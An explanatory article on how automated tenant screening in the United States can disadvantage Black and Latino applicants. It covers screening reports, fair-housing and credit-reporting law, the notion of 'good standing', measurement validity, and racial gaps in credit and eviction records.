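# Racial bias in automated tenant screening and housing access decisions

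## How tenant screening works

Tenant screening is how a landlord checks an applicant before renting them a home. The landlord wants a tenant who will pay the rent on time, look after the home and follow the rest of the lease. Landlords can't observe this in advance, so they look at the applicant's past. In the United States, they mostly do this by buying a tenant screening report from a company. The report combines credit, eviction and criminal records, and often adds a score or a recommendation. A screening rule can disadvantage people of color without mentioning race, because Black and Latino applicants more often have the records that count against them. Landlords, vendors, tenants and civil rights groups disagree about whether such a rule is unfair, illegal, or a sensible precaution with an unfortunate side effect.

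The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination in the sale, rental or financing of housing because of race, color, religion, sex, national origin, disability or familial status (roughly, having children). The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and the Department of Justice enforce it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act treats a screening report much like a credit report, so the company selling it must follow reasonable procedures to make it as accurate as possible. A landlord who rejects an applicant because of the report must tell them so, and the applicant can dispute its contents. Both are U.S. federal laws, and nearly all the evidence on screening is also from the United States, so findings may not carry over to countries with different courts, credit files and subsidies.

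### From the form to the file

Suppose a woman named Angela Brown applies for a two-bedroom apartment. As is usual, she gives her name, date of birth, past addresses, employer and income, agrees to a background check and pays a fee. She has a housing voucher. Six years ago, she withheld rent because her landlord had left the heating broken, and he filed to evict her. The court dismissed the case after he made the repair.

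An eviction filing is a landlord's court claim to remove a tenant, and it creates a record whether or not the tenant loses. Angela's history is realistic. *AI + Tenant Screening* (2026), by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, notes that advisers regularly tell tenants with unrepaired code violations to withhold rent until the landlord either fixes the problem or files for eviction. The Leadership Conference is an advocacy coalition that opposes how landlords use these records, but here it is describing common legal advice.

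A housing voucher is a public subsidy that pays part of a low-income tenant's rent directly to the landlord. HUD funds vouchers through local public housing agencies, and tenants use them to rent on the private market. That part of the rent does not depend on the tenant's own finances. In a lawsuit against the screening vendor SafeRent Solutions, the plaintiffs alleged that its score did not account for this.

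The screening company's software then looks for Angela's records. Such programs usually match the details an applicant disclosed against many data sources, some of them public and some bought from court systems or data aggregators, according to HUD's (2024) guidance on applying the Fair Housing Act to screening. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Rental Housing* (2025), found that HUD had removed this guidance from its website by February 2025. However, the guidance does not appear in HUD's *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026) or in a second list of withdrawals, which Williams (2026) sets out in full in *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents*.

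Another person's history can get into an applicant's file when a screening company matches records to the applicant. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB highlights accuracy problems in two reports on tenant background screening reports* (2022) describes companies that match on name alone or use "wildcard" searches on part of a name, so Angela Brown's report could include the theft conviction of a different Angela Brown or of an Angela Browning. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer finance, declared name-only matching illegal in 2021. According to Upturn's *Response to the FTC's Request for Information on Tenant Screening*, the CFPB has also observed that most screening companies appear to match records automatically, without regular manual checks.

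Old data causes a different error. HUD points out that some of the datasets companies buy are snapshots, and a company that copied the court's records while Angela's case was open will not have the dismissal. GAO counted about 26,700 screening complaints to the CFPB between January 2019 and September 2022, about 17,200 of them about inaccurate information. Complaints come only from people who noticed something wrong and knew where to write, so these figures are not an error rate.

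A typical screening report contains a credit report from one of the three national bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion), criminal records, sex offender and terrorist watch lists, and housing court records, according to *Digital Denials* (Wu, Nelson, Kuehnhoff et al., 2023). Wu and colleagues work at the National Consumer Law Center, a nonprofit that represents the interests of low-income consumers. According to HUD, the court records tend to include eviction cases regardless of outcome and criminal matters as minor as traffic tickets. Some companies add medical debt, student loans, or the number of phone numbers an applicant has had. Software may also check for fraud, such as a false Social Security number or a fabricated pay stub. Industry associations told GAO that fraud detection is one of the main benefits for owners.

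Angela's rent payment history is the obvious thing to check, but it is mostly missing. In November 2022, the CFPB cited industry estimates that the consumer reporting system had rental payment history for 1.7 to 2.3 percent of US renters. Angela's file has plenty about how she handled a credit card but most likely nothing about the 72 months of rent she has paid since the heating dispute.

### A rule, a score or a reader

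What happens next depends on which product the landlord bought, and the same file can produce different answers.

Suppose the landlord rejects anyone with an eviction filing in the past seven years, a window called the lookback period. Angela's filing is six years old, so the software returns "decline", even though her case was dismissed. The same rule passes an applicant who lost an eviction case eight years ago and left owing months of rent. A fixed rule like this is crude, but it is cheap and treats every file alike, and anyone who can see the rule can tell why Angela failed it.

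According to HUD, screening criteria may come from the landlord, the screening company or both, and the company decides the default settings and which options to offer. Karpinski (2025), in *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs*, gives the example of CrimSAFE, a criminal-record filter from CoreLogic, whose screening business is now SafeRent Solutions. Landlords can filter by the type, severity and outcome of an offense, but one category combines traffic accidents with vandalism and property damage, so a landlord who wants to exclude vandals must also exclude people who were in traffic accidents.

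A screening score is a number meant to rank applicants by the risk they pose to a landlord. Statistical scores are derived from data rather than from a written rule about evictions. According to HUD, developers give a model data on a group of people, some of whom landlords evicted, and the model finds which variables are associated with eviction. It then applies those variables to new applicants. TransUnion's *Upgraded screening fills rentals* says that the company's ResidentScore draws on data from 2.7 million renters in apartment buildings and analyzes more than 1,500 attributes. TransUnion reasonably argues that landlords should prefer a model built on tenancies, because lenders' credit scores predict loan repayment and are less reliable for people with thin credit files, which renters often have.

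With this kind of score, Angela's filing might lower her score and a car loan paid on time might raise it again, but she has no way of finding out. Wu and colleagues note that SafeRent names several of the factors in its score (credit bureau data, bankruptcies, past-due accounts, eviction history) but does not disclose how it weighs them. The landlord usually receives the score as a recommendation to accept, decline, or accept with a condition such as a larger deposit. *Tenant Application Screening*, from RICS, an international body for property professionals, describes similar outputs, typically a risk score or a traffic-light rating. A landlord who accepts everyone above a set score is again applying a fixed rule, but one whose criteria are harder to see.

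In the oldest screening method, a person reads the applicant's file. That person can notice that a court dismissed a case, or call the former landlord and ask about problems with the heating. But people can also be inconsistent or prejudiced, and vendors base much of their case for automation on this. In 2022, the CFPB said that corporate landlords' centralized systems were replacing the judgment smaller landlords had traditionally used with a single algorithmic score.

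Vendors and critics both use the term "AI" loosely in tenant screening. The seven-year rule is simple automation that a spreadsheet could handle. A score from a model trained on past tenancies uses machine learning, which is what most people in computing would mean by AI in this setting. GAO says that some screening tools use machine learning, and HUD says that companies increasingly advertise it but disclose few details, so outsiders can rarely confirm what a tool uses. TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing* (2024), an advocacy group's study of California, counts a report as AI-enabled if it contains any score or recommendation. By that definition, Angela's rejection under the seven-year rule counts as an AI decision.

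### What each party sees

The screening company never meets Angela, and the leasing agent who does may never see the company's records. Wu and colleagues quote a Massachusetts property manager who received only a number from CoreLogic. When it fell below the approved level, the manager sent the applicant CoreLogic's contact details without knowing the reason. A legal services attorney in Texas told them of leasing software that shows staff a green or red light. A housing counselor in Oregon, who had once worked for landlords, said that the companies would not let property managers have the underlying data. The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, reported in 2020 that CrimSAFE had a setting that let landlords hide the details behind a decision. With that setting on, Angela's report might mention only a criminal court action.

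Owners withhold the file from leasing agents partly to keep them from making exceptions for applicants they like. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some landlords believe, or have heard from advisers, that following the screening recommendation helps them comply with fair housing law. But leasing staff who can't see the file can't spot errors in it.

In TechEquity's survey of about 400 California landlords, 38 percent received only a score or only a recommendation, without the underlying records. Another 34 percent received only the records, and most of the rest received a mix. When asked how they used a score or recommendation, 37 percent said they followed it and 60 percent said they reviewed it individually.

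Lawyers and advocates who work with tenants report less diligence by landlords. Wu and colleagues surveyed 253 attorneys, advocates and housing counselors in 2023, and of those who answered the question, 46 percent said that private landlords rarely or never look at the underlying data. These respondents mostly meet people whom a landlord has turned away, so they probably see the worst cases. Landlords, in turn, have an incentive to overstate their own diligence. The true rate may well lie between the two accounts, but even the landlords' own figure means that more than a third accept the vendor's answer.

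### How many landlords, and at what price

Sources often say that 90 percent of landlords use screening reports, but the figure is less reliable than its wide use suggests. The Markup reported it in 2020. The Leadership Conference put it at "more than 90 percent" in 2026, but its footnote leads to a 2017 survey published by TransUnion, which sells the reports. TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing Update* (2025) cites The Markup for the claim that up to 90 percent of landlords rely on *AI-powered* reports, but The Markup's figure covered all screening reports.

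In a more recent poll of about 700 landlords by RentRedi, which makes software for landlords, 88 percent ran a screening report, 78 percent contacted references and 61 percent looked at applicants' social media, according to Multifamily Executive's *Background Checks Are Top Tier for Tenant Screening*. RentRedi's *Why Background Checks Are the #1 Priority for Landlords* dates the poll to March and April 2025 and says it covered independent landlords and investors. Landlords who answer a software company's survey are probably keener on software than other landlords. Still, two vendor surveys eight years apart both put the share of landlords who screen at roughly nine in ten, and no source here suggests that screening is not standard practice.

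Scores and recommendations are less common than reports. TechEquity's update added 100 landlords in Georgia and 100 in North Carolina to the California sample, and 60 percent of the total received a report with a score or recommendation. Across the three states, 36.5 percent followed the recommendation without further review. Landlords with one to four units did so slightly more often than larger ones (39 percent against 33), but the sample is too small for that gap to be reliable evidence against the idea that small landlords weigh each case. Only 17.4 percent said they received predictions of an applicant's future behavior, such as breaking the lease or damaging the property. This figure is the closest thing to a count of machine learning use in the field, and it depends on landlords knowing what they bought. The update also lowers the California share receiving scores or recommendations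 from almost two-thirds to 57.5 percent, without explanation.

Wu and colleagues cite about 650 tenant screening companies and estimates of the industry's annual revenue from $1.3 billion to $3 billion, while TechEquity puts the number of companies as high as 2,000. The CFPB's *Tenant Background Checks Market Report* (2022) describes a few large firms and hundreds of small ones.

Applicants generally pay for screening. In 2022 and 2023, 68 percent of renters paid application fees, average fees ranged from $40 to $59 depending on the study, and 9 percent of applicants in one study paid more than $100. A report cost the landlord about $25 to $35, occasionally up to $55. Wu and colleagues suspect that some landlords profit from the difference, which is plausible, although processing an application also takes staff time. Landlords typically charge each adult separately and keep the fee if they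 reject the application. A couple who apply for five apartments at $50 per person spend $500. If the landlord never disclosed a seven-year rule, Angela has paid for a check she could not have passed. GAO found one company with a cheaper arrangement, in which a single form and fee cover applications to several units over 30 days.

### The notice of denial

When a landlord acts against an applicant because of a screening report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an adverse action notice. GlobeSt's *New Crackdown Means Residential Operators Must Provide Better Renter Reports* (2023), a real estate trade press article, explains that adverse action includes rejecting the applicant or asking for a co-signer, a larger deposit or a higher rent. The notice can be written, electronic or oral. It is meant to tell the applicant that a report played a part in the decision and that they can dispute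 the report.

Applicants often receive no notice. Among the advocates whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 48 percent said that private landlords rarely or never send one, and another 34 percent said they only sometimes do. For providers of subsidized housing, 18 percent said rarely or never. Applicants receive copies of the report itself even less often, though there is no good count of how many ever see theirs. The CFPB concluded in 2022 that renters often see little or none of the report before the landlord decides. TechEquity asked about 2,200 renters in its three states which company had screened them, and 3 percent could name one. In California, 76 percent named their landlord or management company instead.

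Applicants exercise their right to dispute an error largely through the screening company that made it. The company generally has 30 days to investigate, and the landlord does not have to hold the apartment in the meantime. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 86 percent of respondents said they had seen landlords ignore a dispute during a pending application and reject the applicant. One of the three screening companies that GAO interviewed lets applicants review their information before they apply and attach an explanatory comment for the owner.

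## What "good standing" means and how it is measured

Good standing is the judgment that a tenant has met, or an applicant will meet, the obligations that the lease and the law place on tenants. These obligations do not include everything a landlord might want in a tenant. A landlord can judge a current tenant largely from the landlord's own records, but has to predict whether an applicant will meet the obligations.

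In ordinary use, "good standing" covers at least five things: the tenant paid the rent in full, paid it on time, kept to the rest of the lease, had no dispute with the landlord, and is someone the landlord would rent to again. A tenant can easily meet some of these and not others. One whose wages arrive on the 5th may always pay in full but four days late, and one with a forbidden dog may have a perfect payment record. Angela Brown had a dispute with her landlord over the heating, and he might well refuse to rent to her again even if she never broke the lease. Under the definition, good standing consists of paying the rent and keeping to the lease, so a dispute or a landlord's reluctance to rent again is only evidence of whether the tenant did those things.

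### The phrase in forms, leases and housing rules

Reference forms mix these meanings. Métis Nation – Saskatchewan's *Tenant Landlord Reference Form* (2025), from an Indigenous government in Canada, has eight questions under the heading "Tenant Standing & Behavior". Most concern conduct, such as punctual rent, damage and proper notice, and the last is whether the landlord would rent to this tenant again. One question is about complaints from neighbors, and a landlord could truthfully answer "yes" even if the tenant had not been noisy.

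*Request for Landlord Reference*, from the landlord association MassLandlords, separates fact from opinion. The association considers only two questions on the form qualitative: whether the tenant ever gave anyone "heartburn", and whether the landlord would rent to them again. Landlords who worry about liability can skip both. The association prefers that its members phone, because most landlords speak frankly and a caller can infer what they leave unsaid. Those calls are useful, but they also let a former landlord pass on a prejudice without leaving any trace.

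Some of these opinions concern things that few leases require. One landlord's form on Mr. Landlord, a website for landlords, distinguishes tenants who handle minor repairs themselves from those who report every problem promptly but take "no initiative". On this form, promptly reporting a leak can count as a weakness, even though a responsible tenant would do so.

In leases, good standing is often a condition of renewal. A clause that appears in several leases on Law Insider, a database of contracts, lets the landlord offer a new lease to a "Tenant in good standing". The clause contains no test of good standing, which leaves the landlord a lot of discretion. The Habitat Group's *Tenant Didn't Comply with Conditions of Renewal Option* (2004) describes a stricter lease, possibly a commercial one, that allowed renewal only if the tenant had "fully and timely performed all terms". The tenant didn't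 qualify because it had not met the insurance requirements and had once been about $10,000 behind on the rent, even though it eventually paid.

Public landlords tend to define good standing explicitly. The City of Toronto's *City Guideline* (2017) has social housing providers report arrears in a spreadsheet with a column headed "Repayment In Good Standing". According to the City's summary of Ontario's rules, a household that owes arrears to a social housing provider can get a rent subsidy only if it has a repayment agreement and keeps to it. A household can therefore be in good standing while it still owes money.

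Toronto Community Housing's *Tenant transfer policy* (2018) takes a similar approach to subsidized tenants who want to move to another of its units. An eviction order rules out the move, but a pending eviction case does not if the household agrees that the case can continue at the new address. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019) denies households in eviction proceedings the right to return after redevelopment, even before a court has ruled. *Requesting a Transfer*, from the nonprofit Ottawa landlord CCOC, adds conditions, including six months of good payment and no active pest problem, though pests may come from the apartment next door.

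Under U.S. federal rules, as reproduced by FindLaw, a landlord considering a voucher holder may look at payment of rent and utilities, care of the home, respect for other residents' peace, crime that threatens others, and compliance with "other essential conditions of tenancy". The agency that issues the voucher might not check any of these. In its *Housing Choice Voucher (Section 8) Program* (2022), the Housing Authority of the County of Santa Cruz tells owners that it checks only income eligibility and does not look for "good tenants". Angela's voucher is therefore not evidence of either good or bad standing.

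In public housing, the agency is the landlord, and the federal rule is more demanding. According to the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), selection criteria must relate to an applicant's own attributes and behavior, not to traits "imputed to a particular group". If unfavorable information turns up, the agency must consider the time, nature and extent of the conduct, whereas a private landlord's seven-year eviction rule is based only on the time.

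### The quality and its measurement

Social scientists use the word "construct" for a quality that nobody can observe directly. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that many of the harms people attribute to automated systems come from a mismatch between a construct and the way a system measures it. Socioeconomic status is a construct, and income is one way to measure it. An artist with a large fortune and a small income has a higher status than their income suggests.

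Their simplest example is height. Each measurement equals the person's true height plus an error:

measured height = true height + error

A screening record is an imperfect measure of good standing, and the worry about race is that its errors run against some groups more than others. Collecting more records of the same kind would not remove those errors. Heights listed on dating websites have a similar problem. Both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more, so the errors do not average out over many profiles as they would over many measurements with a sound ruler.

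Jacobs and Wallach propose one test of reliability and seven of validity. Researchers still use their framework. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), for example, applies it to language models that act as judges. Running the tests properly on a screening score would require the vendor's data, but even without it, we can see what each test would involve.

A reliable measurement stays the same unless the tenant changes. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of an experienced New York teacher whose effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Under a seven-year eviction rule, Angela fails today and passes in about a year without having done anything differently. Older evidence is weaker, but it weakens gradually, and this rule takes her filing from disqualifying to irrelevant overnight. References are less reliable for a different reason, since two landlords may disagree about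 the same tenant. Jacobs and Wallach leave agreement between raters off their list because it matters less for quantitative models, but it matters a good deal for a question like "Would you rent to this tenant again?"

*Face validity* means that the results look plausible, which Jacobs and Wallach treat as a bare minimum. Eviction and credit records mostly meet it, since someone who has twice lost an eviction case over unpaid rent does look riskier, but individual scores may not. *A Home for Digital Equity*, a law review article, describes Monica Douglas, a Black woman in Massachusetts whose SafeRent score fell below a landlord's minimum. She claimed 26 years of positive history with a previous landlord, and blamed the score on a single past eviction and debts unrelated to renting. Because a past eviction is relevant, people could disagree about whether her score looks wrong.

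A measurement has *content validity* if it captures the whole quality and nothing else. When people disagree about a term's meaning, Jacobs and Wallach want whoever measures it to state which meaning they chose. A vendor who predicts eviction filings and markets the result as tenant quality has not done this. The inputs must also be relevant. Upturn, a nonprofit that campaigns for fairness in technology, objects that credit scores reflect credit obligations, while people are more likely to pay rent before any other monthly expense. If so, a missed card payment could mean that the tenant put the rent first. A landlord might answer that someone already missing card payments has little left to fall back on. Finally, the measurement must combine its inputs sensibly, but under the seven-year rule, one dismissed case outweighs Angela's 72 months of paid rent.

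Researchers check *convergent validity* by comparing a measurement with other validated measurements of the same quality. Mary Louis, another Black applicant in Massachusetts, also had a SafeRent score that was too low for her landlord, although she said that references could show 16 years of rent paid on time. When a score and a reference disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The Habitat Group warns landlords that a reference from a relative may be biased or false, and a landlord who wants to be rid of a tenant has a reason to praise that tenant. Agreement can also mislead, because two vendors that count every eviction filing regardless of outcome will tend to agree and to make the same mistakes.

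A measurement lacks *discriminant validity* if it unintentionally captures some other quality. Jacobs and Wallach's example is software that used the cost of patients' care to estimate how much care they needed. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less at the same level of need, and in one system only 18 percent of the patients selected for extra help were Black. In tenant screening, the unwanted quality might be wealth, race, or how quickly a previous landlord went to court. A score fails the test if the racial gap in scores is larger than the gap in conduct. A correlation with race is not enough, because income affects whether people can pay rent and incomes differ by race. The test is stricter for voucher holders. The housing agency pays part of their rent, so a score that counts their debts as heavily as anyone else's is partly measuring wealth.

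*Predictive validity* has a narrower meaning here than in machine learning, where a model passes if it does well on new data of the same kind. Jacobs and Wallach want a measurement to predict related things that its developers left out of it. A score trained on eviction filings might predict next year's filings well simply because the same landlords keep filing. The score would be more impressive if it also predicted missed rent or damage to the apartment.

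A measurement has *hypothesis validity* if it fits what people have good reason to believe about the quality being measured. For instance, moving into a building with a bad boiler shouldn't make someone a bad tenant. If tenants' scores dropped after such moves, the scores would be reflecting their landlords' conduct. Jacobs and Wallach concede that the line between this test and the previous one is blurry.

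*Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the measurement. After her rejection, Louis ended up in a more expensive apartment in an area with more crime. Higher rent is harder to pay, so a low score can help cause the outcome it predicts. Tenants who know that a filing will stay on their record may also stop complaining about the heating. Not screening also has consequences, including lost rent and neighbors who have to live with a dangerous tenant. Jacobs and Wallach reject the separation a vendor might make between a measurement's accuracy and its use, because measurements shape how people understand the quality being measured. Once enough landlords define a good tenant as someone with a clean court record, it becomes difficult to argue that Angela is a good tenant.

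### How a neutral criterion could discriminate

The argument that good standing can discriminate without naming race has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A landlord cannot observe whether an applicant will be a good tenant.
2. Records stand in for that quality.
3. The records reflect how other people treated the applicant, as well as what the applicant did.
4. That treatment differed by race.
5. So applicants who behaved equally well can end up with unequal standing.

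*A Home for Digital Equity* makes the stronger claim that screening tools reproduce segregation because their data come from the institutions that created it. The more modest version above is easier to defend, but landlords can still object to each step.

Landlords can observe much of a current tenant's good standing directly, since a ledger shows whether the tenant paid on May 1. Good standing is harder to observe in applicants. A new landlord rarely has the previous ledger because rent payments seldom appear in screening reports, and even a complete ledger describes a different tenancy, perhaps at a lower rent. Better payment data would reduce this difficulty.

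The second premise is that records are a proxy, a measured item that stands in for something else. Landlords who apply a cutoff or simply follow the vendor's recommendation confuse the proxy with what it stands for, because they decide on the record alone. Landlords who read the file can avoid this by treating a credit score as one piece of evidence to weigh with income and references.

Landlords' strongest replies are to the third premise. Suing takes money and time, and a landlord has little reason to sue a tenant who pays, so a filing usually means something went wrong. But a filing also depends on the landlord's choices, since one tenant who is two weeks late may get a phone call and another a summons.

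A deeper objection is that the cause of a record makes no difference to a forecast. If discrimination by employers left a family without savings and the family then missed its rent, the record is accurate and the risk to the next landlord is real, however unjust its origin. Critics of screening often fail to distinguish this case from a filing against a tenant who owed nothing, which worsens the tenant's record even though the tenant's conduct did not get worse. Only the mistaken filing is a measurement error, and the conclusion about equal conduct requires only errors of that kind. The family's case raises a different question, about who should bear the burden of past injustice, and a landlord with four apartments can fairly ask why they should bear it.

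To support the fourth premise, researchers have to compare tenants who behaved alike, because a racial gap in records can arise without unequal treatment. Groups differ in income, and people with less money miss more payments. Researchers don't have to find prejudice, because if Black tenants more often rent from companies that sue every tenant at the first missed payment, equal conduct will still produce unequal records. The unequal treatment also has to be what affected the record. Banks' refusal to lend to Black families in the 1950s was discriminatory, but it doesn't explain why a landlord would sue a tenant who had paid.

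Some invented numbers show how the conclusion would follow. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 Black tenants and 900 of 1,000 white tenants kept to their leases, but that mistakes and disputes led landlords to file against 54 of the reliable Black tenants and 18 of the reliable white ones. A landlord who rejects everyone with a filing will turn away 6 percent of the reliable Black tenants and 2 percent of the reliable white ones, even without knowing anyone's race. A score trained on those filings will have the same problem. This is called label bias, which means that the recorded outcome differs from the true one more often for one group.

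This argument shows only that rental records *can* be unfair to reliable tenants. How often this happens is an empirical question, and other errors in a tenant's file might partly offset the unfairness. A landlord can accept the whole argument and still reply that, without records, they would have to rely on their impressions of people, which might be worse. That is a serious reason to keep using records until something better is available, but a landlord who gives it concedes that the records are unfair to some reliable tenants.

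### Four hard cases

Angela's withheld rent is the first difficulty in applying the definition. She paid late, had a dispute and was the defendant in an eviction case. If the law in her state allowed her to withhold the rent, she broke no obligation and was in good standing throughout. That is hard to prove, because the court dismissed the case after her landlord repaired the heating and may never have ruled on whether she was entitled to withhold rent.

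Some landlords deal with this in the lease. One clause on Law Insider requires a renter who raises such a defense to show "good faith". The evidence includes written proof that the owner knew about the problem and had a chance to fix it before serving an eviction notice, and that the renter did not cause it. An owner wrote the clause for their own protection, but the list of evidence is sensible. A dated copy of Angela's repair request would be more useful to her next landlord than the court record.

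Suppose the housing agency pays its part of Angela's rent three weeks late. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), she is not responsible for the agency's share, and the landlord cannot end the tenancy because the agency failed to pay. The agency must pay promptly, and in some circumstances it owes the landlord a penalty for lateness, according to the regulation as CustomsMobile republishes it. Angela has met her obligations, but her next landlord might not find that out. Miami-Dade County's *Landlord Reference Form*, for example, has a space for "Balance Owed" but only a general comment box for explaining who owes it. A late subsidy is a nuisance for a landlord with bills to pay, but recording it against the tenant is an error because the agency was responsible for the payment.

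When a landlord sues a tenant and a court clears them, the tenant's standing depends on why the court did so. The court may have found that the tenant owed nothing, or it may have dismissed the case because the landlord made a procedural mistake or because the tenant paid after the landlord filed. A tenant who owed nothing keeps their good standing, but one who paid only after the landlord filed paid late, and a landlord who cares about punctuality is entitled to consider that.

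Miami-Dade County asks landlords whether they filed for eviction and whether the court rendered a judgment. This is better than asking about filings alone, but a judgment for the tenant gets the same "yes" as a judgment against them. Upturn reports that Washington, D.C., and Philadelphia prohibit landlords from considering any eviction record except a judgment for the landlord. GHURA, Guam's public housing authority, comes closer to the definition of good standing, because it generally considers whether the tenant or their guests were at fault when it decides whether to take away a voucher over an eviction.

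Criminal records raise the same issue. *A Home for Digital Equity* describes Mikhail Arroyo, a severely disabled man whose mother wanted him to move in with her. The leasing agents saw only the words "Records Found". The words referred to a retail theft charge that was dismissed, and Arroyo spent another year in a nursing home.

Some applicants have no rental history, such as a 19-year-old leaving home or a widower who has just sold his house. Their past standing is unknown rather than bad. Métis Nation – Saskatchewan requires applicants to account for at least two years of history. Minnesota Housing's *Personal Reference Verification* (2005) lets someone who knows the applicant give a reference in place of a landlord. It asks how the two met and whether the person would rent to the applicant if they were a landlord. People who give these references may want to be kind, and they may never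 have seen the applicant pay a bill.

A scoring system has to assume something about applicants who have no rental history. The teacher-rating model that Jacobs and Wallach discuss assumes at first that each teacher is average, and changes the rating only as evidence comes in. A vendor could treat new renters the same way. A landlord choosing between a newcomer and someone with ten years of paid rent can still reasonably prefer the longer record, and this implies nothing bad about the newcomer. Washington, D.C., deliberately creates a similar gap in the record for voucher holders. According to Upturn, landlords there may not screen them on rental or credit history from before they received the voucher, when they had to pay the whole rent themselves.

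## How credit, eviction and criminal records carry racial disparities

Black Americans have worse credit, eviction and criminal records than white Americans on average. The gap reflects both what people did and how landlords, police and screening companies treated them, in proportions that differ for each kind of record.

### Credit records

Lenders and debt collectors supply most of the information in a credit record. If a borrower misses a credit card payment, the card company usually reports it to the national bureaus once it is 30 days late, and the bureaus can generally show it for seven years. Rent payments mostly aren't reported to the bureaus, so a renter who borrows little has few ways to build a good record. Unpaid bills of several kinds can still damage that record, such as a phone bill that goes to a collector.

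The best-known measurement of the racial gap in credit scores comes from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), which linked about 300,000 credit files from 2003 to the race that people had given the Social Security Administration. When everyone was ranked by score from 0 to 100, White people averaged 54, Latino people 38 and Black people 26. More recently, *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca, English and colleagues, 2025) linked credit files to government data on the whole population and found that Black Americans already had much lower scores by age 25.

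For decades, banks and federal mortgage insurers refused to back loans in Black neighborhoods, which kept many families from building wealth through a home. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances, the median white family had about $285,000 in wealth and the median Black family about $45,000. A family with savings can cover a car repair without missing a credit card payment.

Bakker and colleagues found that income, swings in income and the wealth they could observe explained only a small part of the racial gap in repayment. Where people grew up had a large effect on whether they repaid, even among people with the same income. These findings suggest that having less money is not the only reason Black borrowers miss payments. They also make it harder to treat a credit score as a measure of character, since children don't choose where they grow up. The missed payments behind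 the gap seem to be mostly real, but they are missed payments on debts, which may or may not predict missed rent.

### Eviction records

An eviction record starts when a landlord files a case in court. The court opens a file with the names of the landlord and tenant, the address and the date, and data companies copy it. In *Dismantling the "Scarlet E"*, a law review article that argues for restricting access to these files, Benfer (2026) points out that landlords often name everyone living in the home. A teenager who never signed a lease can therefore have an eviction record. Some landlords file only to collect rent and don't intend to remove anyone.

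Court files don't record the tenant's race, so researchers have to estimate it. In *Racial and Gender Disparities among Evicted Americans*, Hepburn, Louis and Desmond (2020) used eviction cases from 2012 to 2016 in 1,195 counties across 39 states, with about 4.1 million defendants. An algorithm estimated each defendant's race from how common the surname is in each racial group and the racial makeup of the surrounding census tract. It produced probabilities, so one defendant might count as 70 percent Black and 30 percent white. The researchers estimated sex from first names, added up the probabilities for each group, and divided by the number of adult renters in that group. They counted a landlord's repeated filings against the same tenant at the same address within a year as one case.

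| Group | Renters facing a filing each year | Renters with an eviction judgment each year | Share of those sued who faced repeated filings at one address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 6.2% | 3.4% | 14.9% |
| Latino | 3.6% | 1.8% | 13.2% |
| White | 3.4% | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Asian | 2.4% | 1.2% | 11.8% |

Black people made up 19.9 percent of the renters in these counties and 32.7 percent of the eviction defendants. In King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, they were 9 percent of renters and 28.2 percent of defendants. Latino renters had about the same rates as white renters overall, but this varies by place. In Philadelphia, the Reinvestment Fund, a nonprofit that finances and studies low-income neighborhoods, found annual eviction filing rates of 8.8 percent for Black renters, 5.2 percent for Hispanic renters and 3.1 percent for white renters.

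In an average year, courts ordered the eviction of about 113,000 Black women and 83,000 Black men, a difference of 36 percent, mostly because more Black women rent. For the median Black renter, the eviction rate was only 4 percent higher for women than for men. Hepburn and colleagues suggest two reasons why women of color have higher rates than men. They more often sign the lease, because more of the men around them are unemployed or have been in prison, and having children raises the risk of eviction.

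*A comprehensive demographic profile of the US evicted population* (Graetz, Gershenson and colleagues, 2023) matched 38 million eviction cases to Census Bureau records, so it didn't have to estimate tenants' race. It then studied people whose households had answered a detailed census survey the year before the filing. Black people were 18.6 percent of all renters, but 51.1 percent of those in households that faced an eviction filing and 43.4 percent of those in households that a court ordered out. Each year, about one in five Black adult renters lived in a household that faced a filing, compared with 4.2 percent of white adult renters. Black women were more likely than Black men to be named in the case, so when a couple is evicted, the woman may be the only one with a record of it.

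These numbers are much larger than the ones in the table. Graetz and colleagues counted everyone in the household, including people the landlord didn't name, and they believe guessing race from names and addresses understates the gap. Neither reason obviously explains why the Black filing rate is three times as high as in the earlier study while the white rate is only slightly higher. Graetz and colleagues could also match only 65 percent of cases nationally, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but both studies find a large one.

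In both studies, the racial gap is wider for eviction filings than for judgments. So a landlord who rejects anyone with a filing, as under Angela's seven-year rule, will tend to exclude Black applicants more disproportionately than one who counts only cases that landlords won.

The newest data come from the Eviction Lab, the Princeton University group behind both studies. *Preliminary Analysis* (Hartley, 2026) covers 1.23 million eviction cases that landlords filed in 2025 in 38 city areas and 10 states. Black people were 28 percent of renters there and 39 percent of defendants, while white people were 45 percent of renters and 37 percent of defendants. In greater Milwaukee, Black people were 36 percent of renters and 66 percent of defendants. These places differ from those in the 2012 to 2016 data and don't represent the whole country, so although the overall gap looks smaller now, this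 isn't good evidence that it has narrowed.

### Money and landlords' habits

Black renters have less money on average, which must explain some of the gap in eviction filings. In 2023, 56.2 percent of Black renter households spent more than 30 percent of their income on housing, compared with 50 percent of all renters (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2026). That difference seems too small to account for a filing rate nearly twice that of white renters. Savings probably matter more. In an interview carried by Connecticut Public (2021), Hepburn said that Black renters have lower incomes, less stable jobs, smaller savings and relatives who are less able to help in an emergency. He didn't think these differences explained the whole gap, and suspected that landlords were quicker to file against Black tenants who fell behind.

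Graetz and colleagues found that eviction rates fall as income rises, but that Black renters have much higher rates than white renters at the same income. Income therefore can't fully explain the disparity, though differences in savings could still contribute to it. Two tenants who each earn $50,000 are in different positions if only one has three months' rent in the bank.

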